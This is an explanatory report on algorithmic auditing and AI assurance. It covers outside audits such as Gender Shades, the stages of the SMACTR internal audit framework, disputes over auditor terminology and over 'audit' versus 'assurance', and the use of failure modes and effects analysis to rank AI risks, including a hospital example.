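# End-to-end frameworks for algorithmic auditing and their place in AI assurance

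## What are algorithmic audits and AI assurance?

An algorithmic audit is a systematic, evidence-based examination of an algorithmic system, or of the way an organisation built and runs it, against stated expectations. Developers, consultancies, regulators, journalists and academics carry out audits for different reasons. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) lists complying with regulation, certifying against a standard, checking designers' claims, monitoring an organisation's internal practices and looking for vulnerabilities. AI assurance is work that gives other people justified confidence in a claim about an AI system or the organisation behind it. An end-to-end audit covers the whole life of the system, from the first statement of its purpose to its daily operation.

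### The early outside audits

The first audits to draw wide attention came from people with no connection to the developers. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program the US justice system uses to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, and found bias against defendants of colour (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, *Can AI be Auditable?*, 2025). In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial programs that label a photographed face as male or female.

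They first had to build a test set, because the existing ones contained few dark-skinned women (4.4% of the people in the US government's IJB-A, for example). They collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist decided each person's skin type on a six-point scale, and the researchers then counted errors separately for darker women, darker men, lighter women and lighter men. The programs did worst on darker-skinned women, with error rates of up to 34.7%, compared with at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

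*Gender Shades* had some effect on the companies. According to *Saving Face* (2020), Microsoft, which the study audited, and Amazon, which a follow-up audited, both released new versions in response and cited improvements. Clarifai, whose gender classifier had not been publicly audited before, showed notably larger gaps between groups on that task than its competitors. One company is weak evidence, but the result fits the view that publicity helped reduce such gaps. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), a systematic review of algorithm audits, traces many later audits of image software back to *Gender Shades*.

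The same study also shows how little outsiders could learn about the programs. The companies supplied no documentation saying whether their labels referred to gender identity or biological sex, so the researchers could not tell exactly what the programs were meant to do. Nor could they tell from error rates alone which dataset, design decision or missing test had produced the gap.

Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) argue in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* that outside audits tend to come after deployment, when the system has already harmed people. They add that outside auditors see only the model's outputs, since companies often protect training data and intermediate versions as trade secrets. They propose an audit by a dedicated team of company employees, who work alongside the product team before launch and whose findings can lead the company to abandon the product. They named the framework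 SMACTR, after its five stages (scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection).

Raji and colleagues describe a comparable change in financial auditing. When companies began automating their accounts in the 1950s, auditors kept using manual procedures and audited "around the computer". In the 1970s, a scandal at the Equity Funding Corporation and the new US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act pushed companies to build controls into their accounting systems, which gave auditors more reason to examine the systems directly.

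Outside audits can avoid both limits. Verma and colleagues note that outsiders can audit a product before its release. Some developers of the most capable AI systems now give assessors non-public information, usually under individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Even so, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most third-party assessments still rely on public information and publicly accessible products. Internal audits have drawbacks too. Raji and colleagues concede that internal auditors share an interest with the organisation they examine. Verma and colleagues add that companies rarely share internal audit results with outsiders, who do not regard them as credible.

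### Auditee, criteria and evidence

The auditee is the organisation whose system or practices an auditor examines. The most careful definitions of the other basic terms come from accounting, where the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) sets international standards. Its framework for assurance engagements, in the *2021 Handbook Volume 3*, defines criteria as the benchmarks used to measure or evaluate a subject matter. Different criteria can lead to different verdicts on the same business. One evaluator might measure customer satisfaction by the number of complaints resolved to the customer's acknowledged satisfaction, another by the number of repeat purchases in the next three months. Criteria should be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and the framework rules out vague descriptions of expectations.

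AI audits lack formal, universal standards, so Raji and colleagues propose judging a system against the company's own published AI principles, though they acknowledge that critics call such principles vague. An auditor can apply a principle such as "avoid unfair bias" only once somebody has decided how large a difference in error rates between groups is acceptable. Raji and colleagues leave that threshold open, but they note that safety engineers usually define one for the risks they deal with.

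Evidence is the information on which the auditor bases a conclusion. The IAASB asks whether there is enough of it and whether it is relevant and reliable, and warns that more evidence may not make up for poor quality. Evidence is generally more reliable if it comes from outside the auditee, if the auditor obtained it directly instead of asking about it, and if it is in writing. The photographs in *Gender Shades* were strong evidence by these criteria, but only about the programs' outputs.

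### Models and systems

The *Glossary of Terms* (2024) from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration defines a model as an AI system component that uses computational, statistical or machine learning techniques to turn inputs into outputs.

Raji and colleagues give the example of a photo booth that takes the picture when the customer smiles. The model receives an image and decides whether the face in it is smiling. The system also includes the camera, the trigger, the screen with its instructions and the store of face images. Some people do not smile for photographs, because they are autistic or because their culture treats a portrait as a formal occasion, so the booth does not work for them. A test of the model on labelled photographs would miss this failure, because the model correctly classifies these customers as not smiling. One possible remedy, also outside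 the model, is a screen that leaves the smile trigger off by default and asks for permission before starting it.

The distinction matters more when one company builds the model and another builds the product. Davis, Martin and Moon explain in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) that, under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model becomes part of a general-purpose AI system once someone integrates it into an application. They describe how Belo, an Argentine financial technology start-up, lost access to Anthropic's model Claude without warning, which disrupted the service for more than 60 accounts. Examining the model's answers would not have revealed that dependency. Yet most evaluation stops at the model. In a 2025 survey by Rismani and others, which Davis and colleagues cite, 57.3% of responsible-AI measures targeted the model and only 3% the full system.

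Audits often use model cards and datasheets. A model card describes how developers built a model, what uses they intend, and how it performs, including for different groups of people. A datasheet describes how a dataset's makers collected the data, whether the data relate to people, and whether anyone reviewed the collection for ethical problems. Because each document covers only one component of a system, a complete model card and datasheet for the photo booth could still leave out the screen and the trigger.

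### Who audits, and what they examine

Writers on AI auditing agree that the auditor's relationship to the auditee matters, but they disagree about what to call it. They disagree most about how to label consulting firms that the developer hires, and journalists or researchers who have no contract with the developer.

| Source | Firm hired by the developer | Journalist or researcher without a contract |
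|---|---|---|
| *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* | External auditor | Third-party auditor |
| *Addressing the regulatory gap* | Second-party auditor | Third-party auditor |
| *Outsider Oversight* | Third-party auditor, if ostensibly independent | Overseer, not conventionally an auditor |
| *Pragmatic auditing* | Third-party auditor, if given internal access | "Black box" auditor |
| *A Framework for Assurance Audits* | Internal auditor, unless strong safeguards exist | Critic without the access an audit needs |

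The differences follow from what each work is meant to protect. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) argues for including civil society in European AI audits, and reserves "third party" for organisations that have no contract with the developer. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) stays closer to established audit practice, in which an outside auditor takes on a specific engagement and usually works to standards fixed in advance. *Pragmatic auditing* (2024) classifies auditors by their access as well as their employer. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) uses conflict of interest as the test, so a contractor without robust safeguards counts as part of the company's self-assessment. The safeguards it lists include a ban on selling the auditee other services, legal liability for false assurance and government selection of the auditor.

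Even the term "third party" can be ambiguous. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) uses it for individuals outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Read literally, that definition would include a colleague from another department, whom *Pragmatic auditing* would call a second party. In the sections below, an internal auditor is an employee of the auditee, and a contracted auditor is an outsider hired by the auditee. An independent third-party auditor is an outsider whose conclusions the auditee cannot control, either because the two have no contract or because enforceable safeguards prevent it.

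Audits also differ in what they examine. Kim and colleagues use researcher Jakob Mökander's distinction between process audits, which examine a technology provider's governance and quality management, and technology-oriented audits, which examine an AI system's properties and capabilities. Mökander finds little exchange between the two lines of research and argues that an effective audit has to link them. A sound development process can still produce a faulty product, and a good test result is little evidence that the company would notice if performance later declined. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the company as a whole, including its information security, its safety decision-making and the AI systems it uses only internally, since a model can cause harm without reaching a customer.

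### The dispute over "audit" and "assurance"

Raji and colleagues call their examination of the whole development process an audit. This broad use of the term is common. Verma and colleagues define an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation of "processes, systems, or entities", and Brundage and colleagues use "frontier AI auditing" for work that combines periodic deep assessments with continuous monitoring.

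Kim and colleagues use "audit" in a narrower sense and distinguish it from assurance in three ways. In their usage, an audit examines a system's outcomes, mostly happens after deployment, and aims to identify what is wrong and where the system breaks the rules. Assurance examines the process as well as the outcomes, continues throughout the system's life, and helps the people responsible to improve it. They acknowledge that earlier writers, including Raji and colleagues, used "audit" for much of what they call assurance. They say they chose "assurance" partly for its tone, because they wanted a word that sounds proactive and possibly voluntary, without the punitive associations of "audit".

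Kim and colleagues also appeal to business accounting, where, they say, an audit verifies a company's statements and records, and assurance examines the processes that produce those records. International standards instead treat an audit as one kind of assurance engagement. The full title of the IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) refers to "Assurance Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information", which implies that audits are assurance engagements too. The board's framework likewise refers to "audit, review, and other assurance engagements", and ICAEW, a British professional body for accountants, lists audits of financial statements first among the engagements the framework governs. Kim and colleagues agree that an audit is one element of assurance, but differ from the standards on what makes up the rest.

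In an assurance engagement, as the IAASB defines it, a practitioner gathers enough suitable evidence to express a conclusion that raises the confidence of intended users other than the party responsible for the subject matter. The definition covers both outcomes, such as a year's financial results, and processes, such as internal control. The IAASB places consulting outside the framework, so helping a client improve does not make an engagement assurance. An assurance report may contain recommendations, but the practitioner has to keep them clearly separate from the conclusion.

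Under the accountants' definition, an internal audit is not assurance if only the product team reads the result, because nobody else gains confidence from it. It can be assurance if senior managers rely on the conclusion to decide whether to launch the system, because the framework allows the responsible party and the intended users to belong to the same organisation. The NTIA is less clear. In its glossary, it calls an audit "an assurance tool" and accepts that organisations can audit their own systems, but then reserves the word "audit" for independent evaluations.

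Some writers doubt that much of what is called AI auditing counts as auditing. Davis and colleagues identify three conditions that audits meet in safety-critical industries such as aerospace: the auditors are independent and external, the process is traceable and follows a standard, and the tests are done at the same level as the faults, so a fault of the whole system requires a test of the whole system. AI audits often lack independent oversight, and 65.5% of the 58 documents on system-level AI audits that Davis and colleagues reviewed proposed an approach instead of applying an existing one.

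The sections below use "audit" as Raji and colleagues do and "assurance" as accountants do. An audit is a systematic, evidence-based examination of a system, or of how an organisation built and runs it, against stated expectations. Anyone can carry it out, before or after deployment. An audit provides assurance when it ends in a stated conclusion that people who aren't responsible for the system can rely on.

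## What does each stage of the SMACTR framework require?

SMACTR is a procedure for a company that has already decided to audit one of its own products before launch. The auditors write or collect documents at each of the five stages, then condense them into a report that helps managers decide whether to release the product. Eight of the nine people who designed the framework worked at Google. The ninth, Inioluwa Deborah Raji, was a fellow at the Partnership on AI, whose partners include Google.

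Raji and colleagues illustrate the procedure with an invented software consultancy that has five AI principles: transparency; justice, fairness and non-discrimination; safety and avoidance of harm; responsibility and accountability; and privacy. One of its two clients owns the photo booths described above and wants a smile detector to trigger their cameras. The other wants a tool that screens for child abuse, similar to real tools that researchers and journalists have studied. Because both projects are hypothetical, they show how an audit should proceed but provide no evidence that it would catch problems in practice.

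The product and engineering teams supply some of the documents, and the auditors write most of the others.

| Stage | From the product and engineering teams | From the auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Statement of ethical objectives and AI principles; product requirements document | Social impact assessment; ethical review |
| Mapping | Existing records of the design and of past versions | Stakeholder map; contact list; interview findings |
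| Artifact collection | Model cards; datasheets; design documents | Checklist of expected documents |
| Testing | – | Test results; ethical risk analysis chart |
| Reflection | Mitigation plan, jointly with the auditors | Mitigation plan, jointly with the engineers; final risk analysis; summary report |

### What SMACTR borrows from other industries

Many of these documents are modelled on ones from older industries. Raji and colleagues took design checklists, traceability and failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) from aerospace. Traceability is the ability to link each requirement to its source and to the part of the design that meets it. An FMEA lists the ways each part or step could fail, with the causes, effects and priority of each failure. A well-known weakness of checklists is that people tick the boxes without thinking, so Raji and colleagues advise against yes/no questions and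 suggest, for example, asking engineers to describe how they assess ethical risks.

US federal law requires medical device makers to maintain "design controls", which are documented procedures for ensuring that the finished device matches its intended use and that the maker has anticipated and reduced its risks. The intended use determines how strict the controls must be, so a deep brain implant, in the highest risk class, needs stricter controls than a tongue depressor, in the lowest. By the same reasoning, an algorithm that can identify either cats or tumours needs stricter controls when it is used to identify tumours. The maker keeps the evidence in a design history file, which must accurately record the product and its development. The file includes a hazard analysis that the maker updates after discovering new risks.

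The idea that internal auditors should be able to see whatever they need comes from finance, where they typically have unrestricted access to information, people and records across the organisation, including work it has outsourced. SMACTR depends on similar access, and Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, show what auditors lose without it. They examined the recommendation system of the social network X using code published by the company. The code lowers the score of posts from accounts the viewer does not follow, by a default factor of 0.75, but they could not tell whether the live system uses that value. An internal auditor could have learned this by asking an engineer. They found 13 places where the live system depends on something missing from the release, and they compare this list of gaps to what SMACTR's mapping and artifact collection stages would produce if auditors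 had no access to engineers or undisclosed settings.

Internal auditors outside heavily regulated industries usually ask product teams what could go wrong at each step and record the answers in a risk register. Raji and colleagues adopt this approach but note that critics of risk-only governance, citing the 2008 financial crisis, argue that it cannot anticipate the most profound effects of new technology. SMACTR auditors should therefore also ask broader "what if" questions about the society in which people will use the product.

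These practices may not transfer easily to AI. Aerospace and medical device companies tend to write down their requirements first and document each later step. AI teams usually develop products in quick iterations and may never write the requirements down, which would leave an auditor with nothing to trace a model's output back to. Internal audits are also not the only reason the older industries are safe. Raji and colleagues cite a rate of one commercial airline accident per two million flights and attribute it to the joint work of manufacturers, airlines, governments and regulators.

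### Scoping

At the scoping stage, the auditors establish what the product is for, whom it might affect and which principles it should satisfy. The product and engineering teams give them a statement of their ethical objectives, standards and AI principles. The product team also provides either a project proposal or a product requirements document, which specifies what the product should do. The auditors draw on these documents to list the intended uses. They then look for similar products elsewhere in the company, at competitors and in neighbouring industries, because the audited product may share their problems. The auditors have little contact with the system at this stage.

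The auditors next write a social impact assessment, in which they identify how the system could change people's lives, including their health, communities, political systems, and personal and property rights. They also judge how severe the harms would be in the system's particular setting, because the same error can be trivial in one setting and grave in another.

The assessment informs an ethical review, in which reviewers consider who the system is likely to affect and how, and whether the project fits the company's principles. Raji and colleagues suggest an internal review board like those that protect the subjects of medical research. The reviewers should include independent experts in the field and members of marginalised groups, because developers may not notice the assumptions they have built into a product. Another technique is to ask people for a preliminary judgement and then ask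 whether they might come to regret it.

Scoping is quick for the photo booth, where the worst outcomes the auditors foresee are inconvenience, dissatisfaction and the exclusion of some customers. If the screening tool's model works badly, it could contribute to a child's death or the separation of a family. The auditors also have more to consider for this tool, because the client could approach the problem in many ways and give the model various roles in the wider system.

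The auditors first receive a partial description of the system, the product requirements document. A product team writes it during planning, so it records intentions, and the finished product may differ. In *AuditMAI* (2024), by contrast, auditors need a description of the system's main data flows and algorithmic modules before they can set the scope.

### Mapping

In the mapping stage, the auditors review what already exists and who made it, still without running any tests. They draw up a stakeholder map, which records who worked on the product, who is helping with the audit and what each person contributed. The company can later use it to trace responsibility for a decision or to find someone who can answer a question. The map covers people inside the organisation, while the social impact assessment covers the families and photo booth customers whom the systems affect.

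The auditors then interview people close to the development work, using methods inspired by ethnography. Raji and colleagues justify this step by citing the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who observed that decisions that are each correct in their limited context can combine to cause a failure in a complex system. For example, one engineer may choose a sensible dataset and another a sensible model architecture, while neither knows how the two choices will affect the final product. An auditor who read only the documents each engineer wrote might find nothing wrong.

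Interviews can also reveal value judgements that a team has made without noticing. Suppose an engineer on the screening tool must choose the score above which it flags a family. A false positive adds to the workload of overstretched staff and may lead them to separate a family that could have recovered. A false negative may leave a child injured or dead. With a given model, reducing one kind of error usually increases the other, so the engineer is deciding how to weigh these harms against each other. Raji and colleagues argue that nobody can make this choice without reference to the values of the organisation, the team or the engineer. They want auditors to make those values explicit and to note what the team's metrics leave out.

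The FMEA also begins during mapping, and the auditors use it to decide which possible failures to test first. For the screening tool, the first failures on the list already threaten the safety principle. For the photo booth, where the worry about exclusion had been general, the auditors can now identify which customers a smile trigger would exclude, including people who simply want a different kind of picture.

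This stage also includes a map of the product development lifecycle and an "engineering system overview". The overview matters most when several models contribute to one product, and it can be more accurate than the requirements document because engineers have built at least part of the system by the time anyone writes it. Yet Raji and colleagues mention it only briefly, in a list, without specifying who should write it or what it should contain, while they devote separate subsections to the stakeholder map and the interviews.

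The auditors complete the social impact assessment and the ethical review before they see the overview. They may have to redo both if the overview reveals something that the requirements document omitted, such as stored images of customers' faces. Raji and colleagues describe how auditors update the FMEA later in the audit, but they do not describe a return to the scoping documents.

### Artifact collection

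The auditors now gather the records that the product team should have produced during development. They work from a checklist of expected documents, which must be complete before the main review can begin. The checklist also helps them assess the development process, since a missing document may mean the team skipped a step.

The auditors mainly collect model cards and datasheets. For a product that is more than a model, they may also collect design documents, system architecture diagrams and retrospectives, in which a team looks back on finished work. Ideally the product team writes all of these as it goes along. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that in practice the records may be scattered across several teams or may not exist. The auditors can write missing documents themselves or, in some cases, require the product team to write them.

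As a result, the auditors may end up writing part of the system's description themselves. This is better than having no description, and auditors who have interviewed the engineers may be well placed to write one. But auditors who misunderstand a component could include their mistake in the description and then plan their tests around it. The risk would be lower if the engineers who built the component checked the description. Raji and colleagues suggest that auditors and engineers reconstruct missing documents together, and that the audit can recommend better documentation for future work.

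These records are also useful early on because a machine learning model blends its data sources, and a change to one source can affect the model's behaviour everywhere. Engineers then struggle to isolate the effect of any single improvement. Raji and colleagues expect that explicitly documenting the purpose, data and model would help teams identify hazards sooner.

For the photo booth, the model card lists a possible misuse in which somebody takes a smile as proof that the customer is happy. The datasheet describes CelebA, the public dataset the consultancy uses to build its detector. CelebA contains 202,599 face images with labels for 40 attributes, including smiling. Women make up 58.1% of the dataset and men 42%. People aged 45 or under make up 77.8%.

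*Diversity in Faces* (Merler, Ratha and colleagues, 2019) reports that 14.2% of the people in CelebA are darker-skinned and 85.8% are lighter-skinned. Raji and colleagues cite the paper for these figures but reverse them.

The slip is harmless in an invented example, but in a real audit it could lead to the wrong fix. The consultancy ends its audit by proposing to add pictures of the groups that CelebA underrepresents. A team that trusted the reversed figures would add lighter-skinned faces and make the imbalance worse. The checklist would not reveal the error because it confirms only that a datasheet exists, so someone would have to compare the datasheet with its source or with the images. Even the correct figures need care. Merler and colleagues warn that "darker" and "lighter" do not mean the same thing in all the datasets they compare, because the methods of classifying skin differed.

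### Testing

The auditors do most of their hands-on work in the testing stage. They test whether the system complies with the company's principles, starting with the failures ranked highest in the FMEA. They also study the collected documents and begin to judge how likely each failure is. Raji and colleagues prescribe no standard set of tests, because the right tests depend heavily on the system and the organisation.

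*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* describes adversarial testing in the most detail. In this method, auditors try to make the system fail by crafting inputs they expect to cause trouble, instead of measuring average performance on a large sample. Some of these inputs can represent people who belong to several groups at once, like the darker-skinned women in *Gender Shades*, since a system may treat them worse than tests of each group alone would suggest. The method differs from the better-known attack that changes an image's pixels too subtly for a person to notice, although auditors can use both.

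For the smile detector, the auditors would use images designed to confuse the model in the ways the FMEA predicts. For the screening tool, they would run varied personal profiles through the model. They could then alter details that correlate with race or socioeconomic status and see whether the predictions change. If two profiles differ only in such a detail and receive very different scores, the model may have learned a biased association.

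The auditors add the test results to the FMEA and draw up an ethical risk analysis chart. They rate each risk high, mid or low by combining the severity of the failure with its likelihood. They take the severity from earlier work such as the social impact assessment and the interviews, and estimate the likelihood from how often the failure occurred during adversarial testing.

That estimate of likelihood is weak. Suppose the auditors pick 50 difficult images and the smile detector gets 20 of them wrong. They have learned that the detector can fail, and perhaps what triggers the failure, but they can't conclude that it will fail for 40% of customers, because they chose the images for their difficulty. To estimate the real rate, they would need a sample that resembles the people who use the booths. The chart is more useful as a list of problems to investigate than as a measure of how common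 they are.

In the two invented projects, the chart shows an immediate threat to the privacy principle. The screening tool uses data about children, and the photo booth collects images of faces, which are biometric data. The auditors also find that the booth works less well for some underrepresented groups, which threatens the fairness principle. They needed tests to find this, but a description of the data each system collects would have revealed the privacy risks at scoping.

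### Reflection

At the last stage, the auditors compare the test results with the ethical expectations from scoping, finalise the risk analysis and identify the principles that a launch would put at risk. Raji and colleagues ask them to consider that real-world data may not resemble the training data, and that people may use the model in ways its designers never intended. Researchers have found large gaps between the intended and actual uses of algorithms in criminal justice and web journalism.

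The auditors and engineers then write a mitigation plan together. It lists the most important risks and failed tests that the engineering team can address, either before deployment or in a later version. As with medical devices, the aim is to reduce the risks as far as is reasonably practicable.

The plan for the photo booth could include several changes:

- The engineers train a new version of the model on more diverse data before the client considers deployment.
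- The team defines a smile as a favourable pose for a photograph and makes no claim about the customer's emotions.
- The smile trigger stays off until the customer agrees to use it.
- The booth displays a notice about consent and the safe storage of face data.

Once the team has met these conditions, the consultancy could approve the project. Only the first change involves retraining the model.

The consultancy may instead stall or cancel the screening tool, because the auditors doubt both the ethics of the use case and the team's ability to carry out a mitigation plan when the stakes are so high. Better training data would not resolve the ethical doubt. The auditors already knew much of the case against the tool at scoping, when they noted that a poor model could lead to deaths and family separations. Raji and colleagues do not specify how bad an ethical review must be to stop a project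 at scoping, so a company could spend a lot of money on a system before deciding that it should never have started.

All the documents go into an algorithmic design history file, modelled on the one that medical device makers keep. The file should let a reader reconstruct the key decisions and events in the product's development. It should also point to evidence that the team followed the organisation's values and that the product's benefits outweigh its risks. If customers complained a year after launch that the photo booth did not respond to them, an investigator could look up whether the team had foreseen the problem and what it had decided to do.

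The file also brings together the requirements document, the system overview, the model card and the datasheet, which each describe part of the system. Different people may have written them at different times, and a reader can now check them for contradictions. But the auditors have finished their tests by this point, so if the requirements document lists a component that the overview omits, they may discover too late that they never tested it.

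Finally, the audit team summarises the file in a report, which compares the findings with the ethical objectives and any related engineering requirements. The report can lead managers to abandon a product, but Raji and colleagues give the auditors no power to block a launch.

### Limits of the framework

SMACTR applies only after somebody has chosen a system to audit. Raji and colleagues leave that choice to each organisation and call it a research topic of its own. They also allow companies to use a lighter version of the process. A company could therefore audit its photo booths in full and its screening tool lightly or not at all, and still follow the framework. This flexibility makes SMACTR easier to adopt, but the framework does little to stop a company that wants to avoid awkward findings.

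The lack of a threshold for acceptable results matters most at the end of an audit. If the retrained smile detector still works better for some groups than for others, the consultancy cannot say whether the gap is small enough, so the company that wants to launch the product ends up deciding.

Raji and colleagues warn that an audit can become reputation management because internal auditors share their company's interests. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* describes this as "audit-washing", in which an inadequate audit gives false assurance that a company complies with laws and norms, and the company takes credit for work it has not done. The paper calls for guardrails on internal audits.

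The main safeguard in SMACTR is the procedure itself, which auditors commit to in advance and document at each step. In support, Raji and colleagues cite international surveys of tax compliance, which found that a fixed and vetted audit method was among the most effective ways to persuade companies to respect the results and pay in full. The comparison is loose, because tax authorities can usually impose penalties, whereas SMACTR auditors have to persuade their own employer. A fixed procedure may still help them, since a manager who skipped a stage would leave a visible gap in the file.

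SMACTR is also weaker on what happens after launch. None of its five stages is specifically about monitoring, although Raji and colleagues recommend adversarial testing of products already in use, and medical device makers keep monitoring products for safety problems after a sale. *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (2026), which compares several audit frameworks, places SMACTR among those whose limitations appear in operations. If the client later installed the photo booths in a country with different customs about smiling, the audit's conclusions might no longer hold, and SMACTR sets no date for a new audit.

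In response to these objections, Raji and colleagues argue that internal audits complement external ones and are not sufficient on their own. External auditors can use the documents that internal auditors produce. In aviation, finance and pharmaceuticals, too, internal audits are only one part of a wider system of checks.

The reply is reasonable, but it depends on the company being willing to release the documents. No stage of SMACTR requires a company to publish anything, and Verma and colleagues observe that companies rarely share their internal audit results. A thorough design history file can help managers make a better decision even if nobody else reads it, but it can support an external audit only if the auditors can see it.

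## How does failure modes and effects analysis work in an audit?

SMACTR auditors use failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) to decide which failures to test for first. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (Younus, Kabir and colleagues, 2025) traces the method to MIL-P-1629, a procedure that the US armed forces introduced in 1949 to classify equipment failures by their consequences for a system's success and safety. NASA later adopted the method, and by the late twentieth century commercial manufacturers were using it too.

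The Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980) combined the list of failures with a ranking by severity and probability. It required engineers to start the analysis early in the design phase, when the results could still influence the design, and to identify all single points of failure, meaning parts whose failure would bring down the whole system.

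The department withdrew the standard in 1998, but the method remains common. The engineering society SAE International's standard, *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)* (2026), covers software as well as physical products. The society stresses that the result should be better designs and processes, "not forms or databases that are filled out". Younus and colleagues find that companies still often treat FMEA as a compliance exercise.

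An auditor can apply FMEA to the parts of a product (a design FMEA) or to the steps of an activity (a process FMEA). For the photo booth, the auditor could examine the camera, the model and the screen, or follow the process from collecting face images to taking a customer's picture.

### The procedure

An FMEA usually has seven steps:

1. The team divides the product into parts, or the process into steps.
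2. For each part or step, the team lists the failure modes, which are the ways it could fail.
3. The team works out the causes and effects of each failure mode.
4. The team scores the severity of the effect (S), how often the failure occurs (O) and how difficult it is to detect (D), each from 1 to 10.
5. The team multiplies the scores to get the risk priority number: RPN = S × O × D.
6. The team acts on the failures with the highest numbers.
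7. The team scores the failures again, and repeats the process until the remaining risk is acceptable.

Younus and colleagues reproduce an example from a car industry handbook about a window motor. The cause is that a small component called the brush card body bends. The failure mode is that the system carrying current to the motor's coils then sometimes connects the wrong ones. The effect is that the motor turns too slowly and with too little force, which the handbook gives a severity of 6. Engineers analysing the whole door could instead treat the weak motor as the failure mode and a stuck window as the effect, so a team has to decide which level it is working at.

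The team must also decide how much to analyse at once. *Beyond the ML Model* (2023) divides the development of text-to-image systems into three parts, such as preparing the training data. The lead author took 10 to 12 hours to apply FMEA to one part, and three co-authors commented on drafts.

The detection score is easy to get backwards. The formula works only if a failure that people will almost certainly miss scores 10. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) reverses the scale, assigning 10 to the failures that people are most likely to detect. Anyone who multiplied those scores would prioritize the failures that are easiest to catch.

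### An example from a hospital

*Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications* (Mercolli, Rominger and Shi, 2024) applies FMEA to a simplified hospital process. A scanner produces an image of a cancer patient, an AI system marks possible tumours, and doctors interpret the result and choose a treatment. The AI system cannot act on the patient directly. The procedure comes from radiation oncology, where hospitals already run complex machines that can seriously harm patients.

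An occurrence score of 1 means the failure happens less than 0.01% of the time, and a score of 10 means it happens more than 5% of the time. Severity runs from "no effect" to "catastrophic". The published paper and its preprint, *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022), define the detection score differently. In the preprint, a score of 10 means people miss the failure more than 20% of the time, while in the published paper it means they catch the failure no more than 20% of the time. A failure that doctors miss half the time would therefore score 10 under the preprint's definition but less under the published one.

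The table lists all the failures that Mercolli and colleagues scored, in order of priority.

| Failure mode | Cause | O | S | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty prediction | Model is not robust | 3 | 8 | 10 | 240 |
| Faulty interpretation | Human error | 3 | 10 | 4 | 120 |
| Faulty interpretation | Faulty AI output | 6 | 10 | 2 | 120 |
| Wrong treatment decision | Insufficient decision support | 3 | 10 | 4 | 120 |
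| Faulty interpretation | Poor reading conditions | 2 | 10 | 2 | 40 |
| Wrong treatment | Faulty prescription | 2 | 10 | 2 | 40 |
| Faulty prediction | Improper input | 2 | 5 | 3 | 30 |
| Wrong treatment decision | Miscommunication | 2 | 10 | 1 | 20 |
| Wrong treatment | Treatment wrongly applied | 2 | 10 | 1 | 20 |
| Faulty data transfer | Network failure | 4 | 4 | 1 | 16 |
| Faulty data transfer | Wrong data format | 1 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
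| Faulty prediction | Hardware failure | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |

A hardware failure ranks last because it is rare and staff would notice it at once, although it could delay treatment. The non-robust model could miss a tumour without anyone noticing, so it ranks first. Its score of 240 partly reflects a lack of information, since Mercolli and colleagues knew nothing about the model's robustness and assumed the worst. They recommend the same caution to any hospital that cannot examine the software it buys, and note that risk assessments of medical devices are rarely public.

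The preprint also shows why good test results may not justify a low occurrence score. It describes a model trained to outline the liver using scans from 131 patients. The model did well on the test images, scoring 0.857 on a measure of overlap where 1 is perfect. But altering an image so slightly that a person would hardly notice made the model's outline clearly worse.

The first round of scoring leaves out any checks the hospital already has, to avoid biasing the scores. For the second round, Mercolli and colleagues use a fault tree, a diagram that traces a harm back to its possible causes. In their tree, a faulty AI output leads to a wrong prescription only if the doctors also miss the error. The hospital can therefore reduce the risk without changing the model, for example by training the doctors, allowing more time for reading scans or requiring a second person to approve each decision.

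Mercolli and colleagues do not estimate how far such a check would lower the detection score. If it lowered the score from 10 to 2, the RPN would fall from 240 to 3 × 8 × 2 = 48, and the three failures at 120 would become the most urgent.

The model would still fail just as often, and the lower number would be right only if the doctors caught its errors. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, include automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily, among the conditions that affect how people handle technical failures. An auditor could test the check by giving doctors scans on which the AI has made known errors and counting how many they catch. A written rule that a second doctor must sign would be much weaker evidence that the check works.

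Mercolli and colleagues add in the preprint that a hospital relying only on the doctors would have just one barrier between a model failure and the patient. They suggest that hospitals also test the model regularly on their own images, including corrupted ones.

### Problems with the risk priority number

The same table shows how the RPN can mislead. A miscommunication that leads to the wrong treatment has the highest possible severity, yet it scores only 20, below an improper input with a severity of 5. The researchers assumed staff would almost always catch the miscommunication in time. If that assumption is wrong, a potentially fatal failure will be near the bottom of the list.

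Different failures can also have the same risk priority number (RPN). Human error and faulty AI output both score 120 as causes of a faulty interpretation, but they call for different remedies because the faulty output is more common and the human error is harder to detect. Such ties are frequent because the 1,000 possible combinations of scores produce only 120 different RPNs.

Mercolli and colleagues ask whether it is meaningful to multiply the scores at all. Multiplying the measured frequency of a failure by the chance that nobody catches it and the size of the harm would give the expected harm. But FMEA scores are ordinal, meaning they rank failures without measuring how far apart they are. An occurrence score of 10 is ten times a score of 1, but on the hospital's scale it represents failures that are at least 500 times as frequent. If every step on that scale raised the frequency by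 the same factor, each would roughly double it. Yet a move from 1 to 2 doubles the RPN, while a move from 9 to 10 raises it by only 11%.

The ranking also depends on how the team numbers the scale. If the researchers had labelled a catastrophe 100 instead of 10, the RPN for human error would have risen from 120 to 1,200 and overtaken the non-robust model at 240, even though neither the order of the severities nor anything in the hospital had changed.

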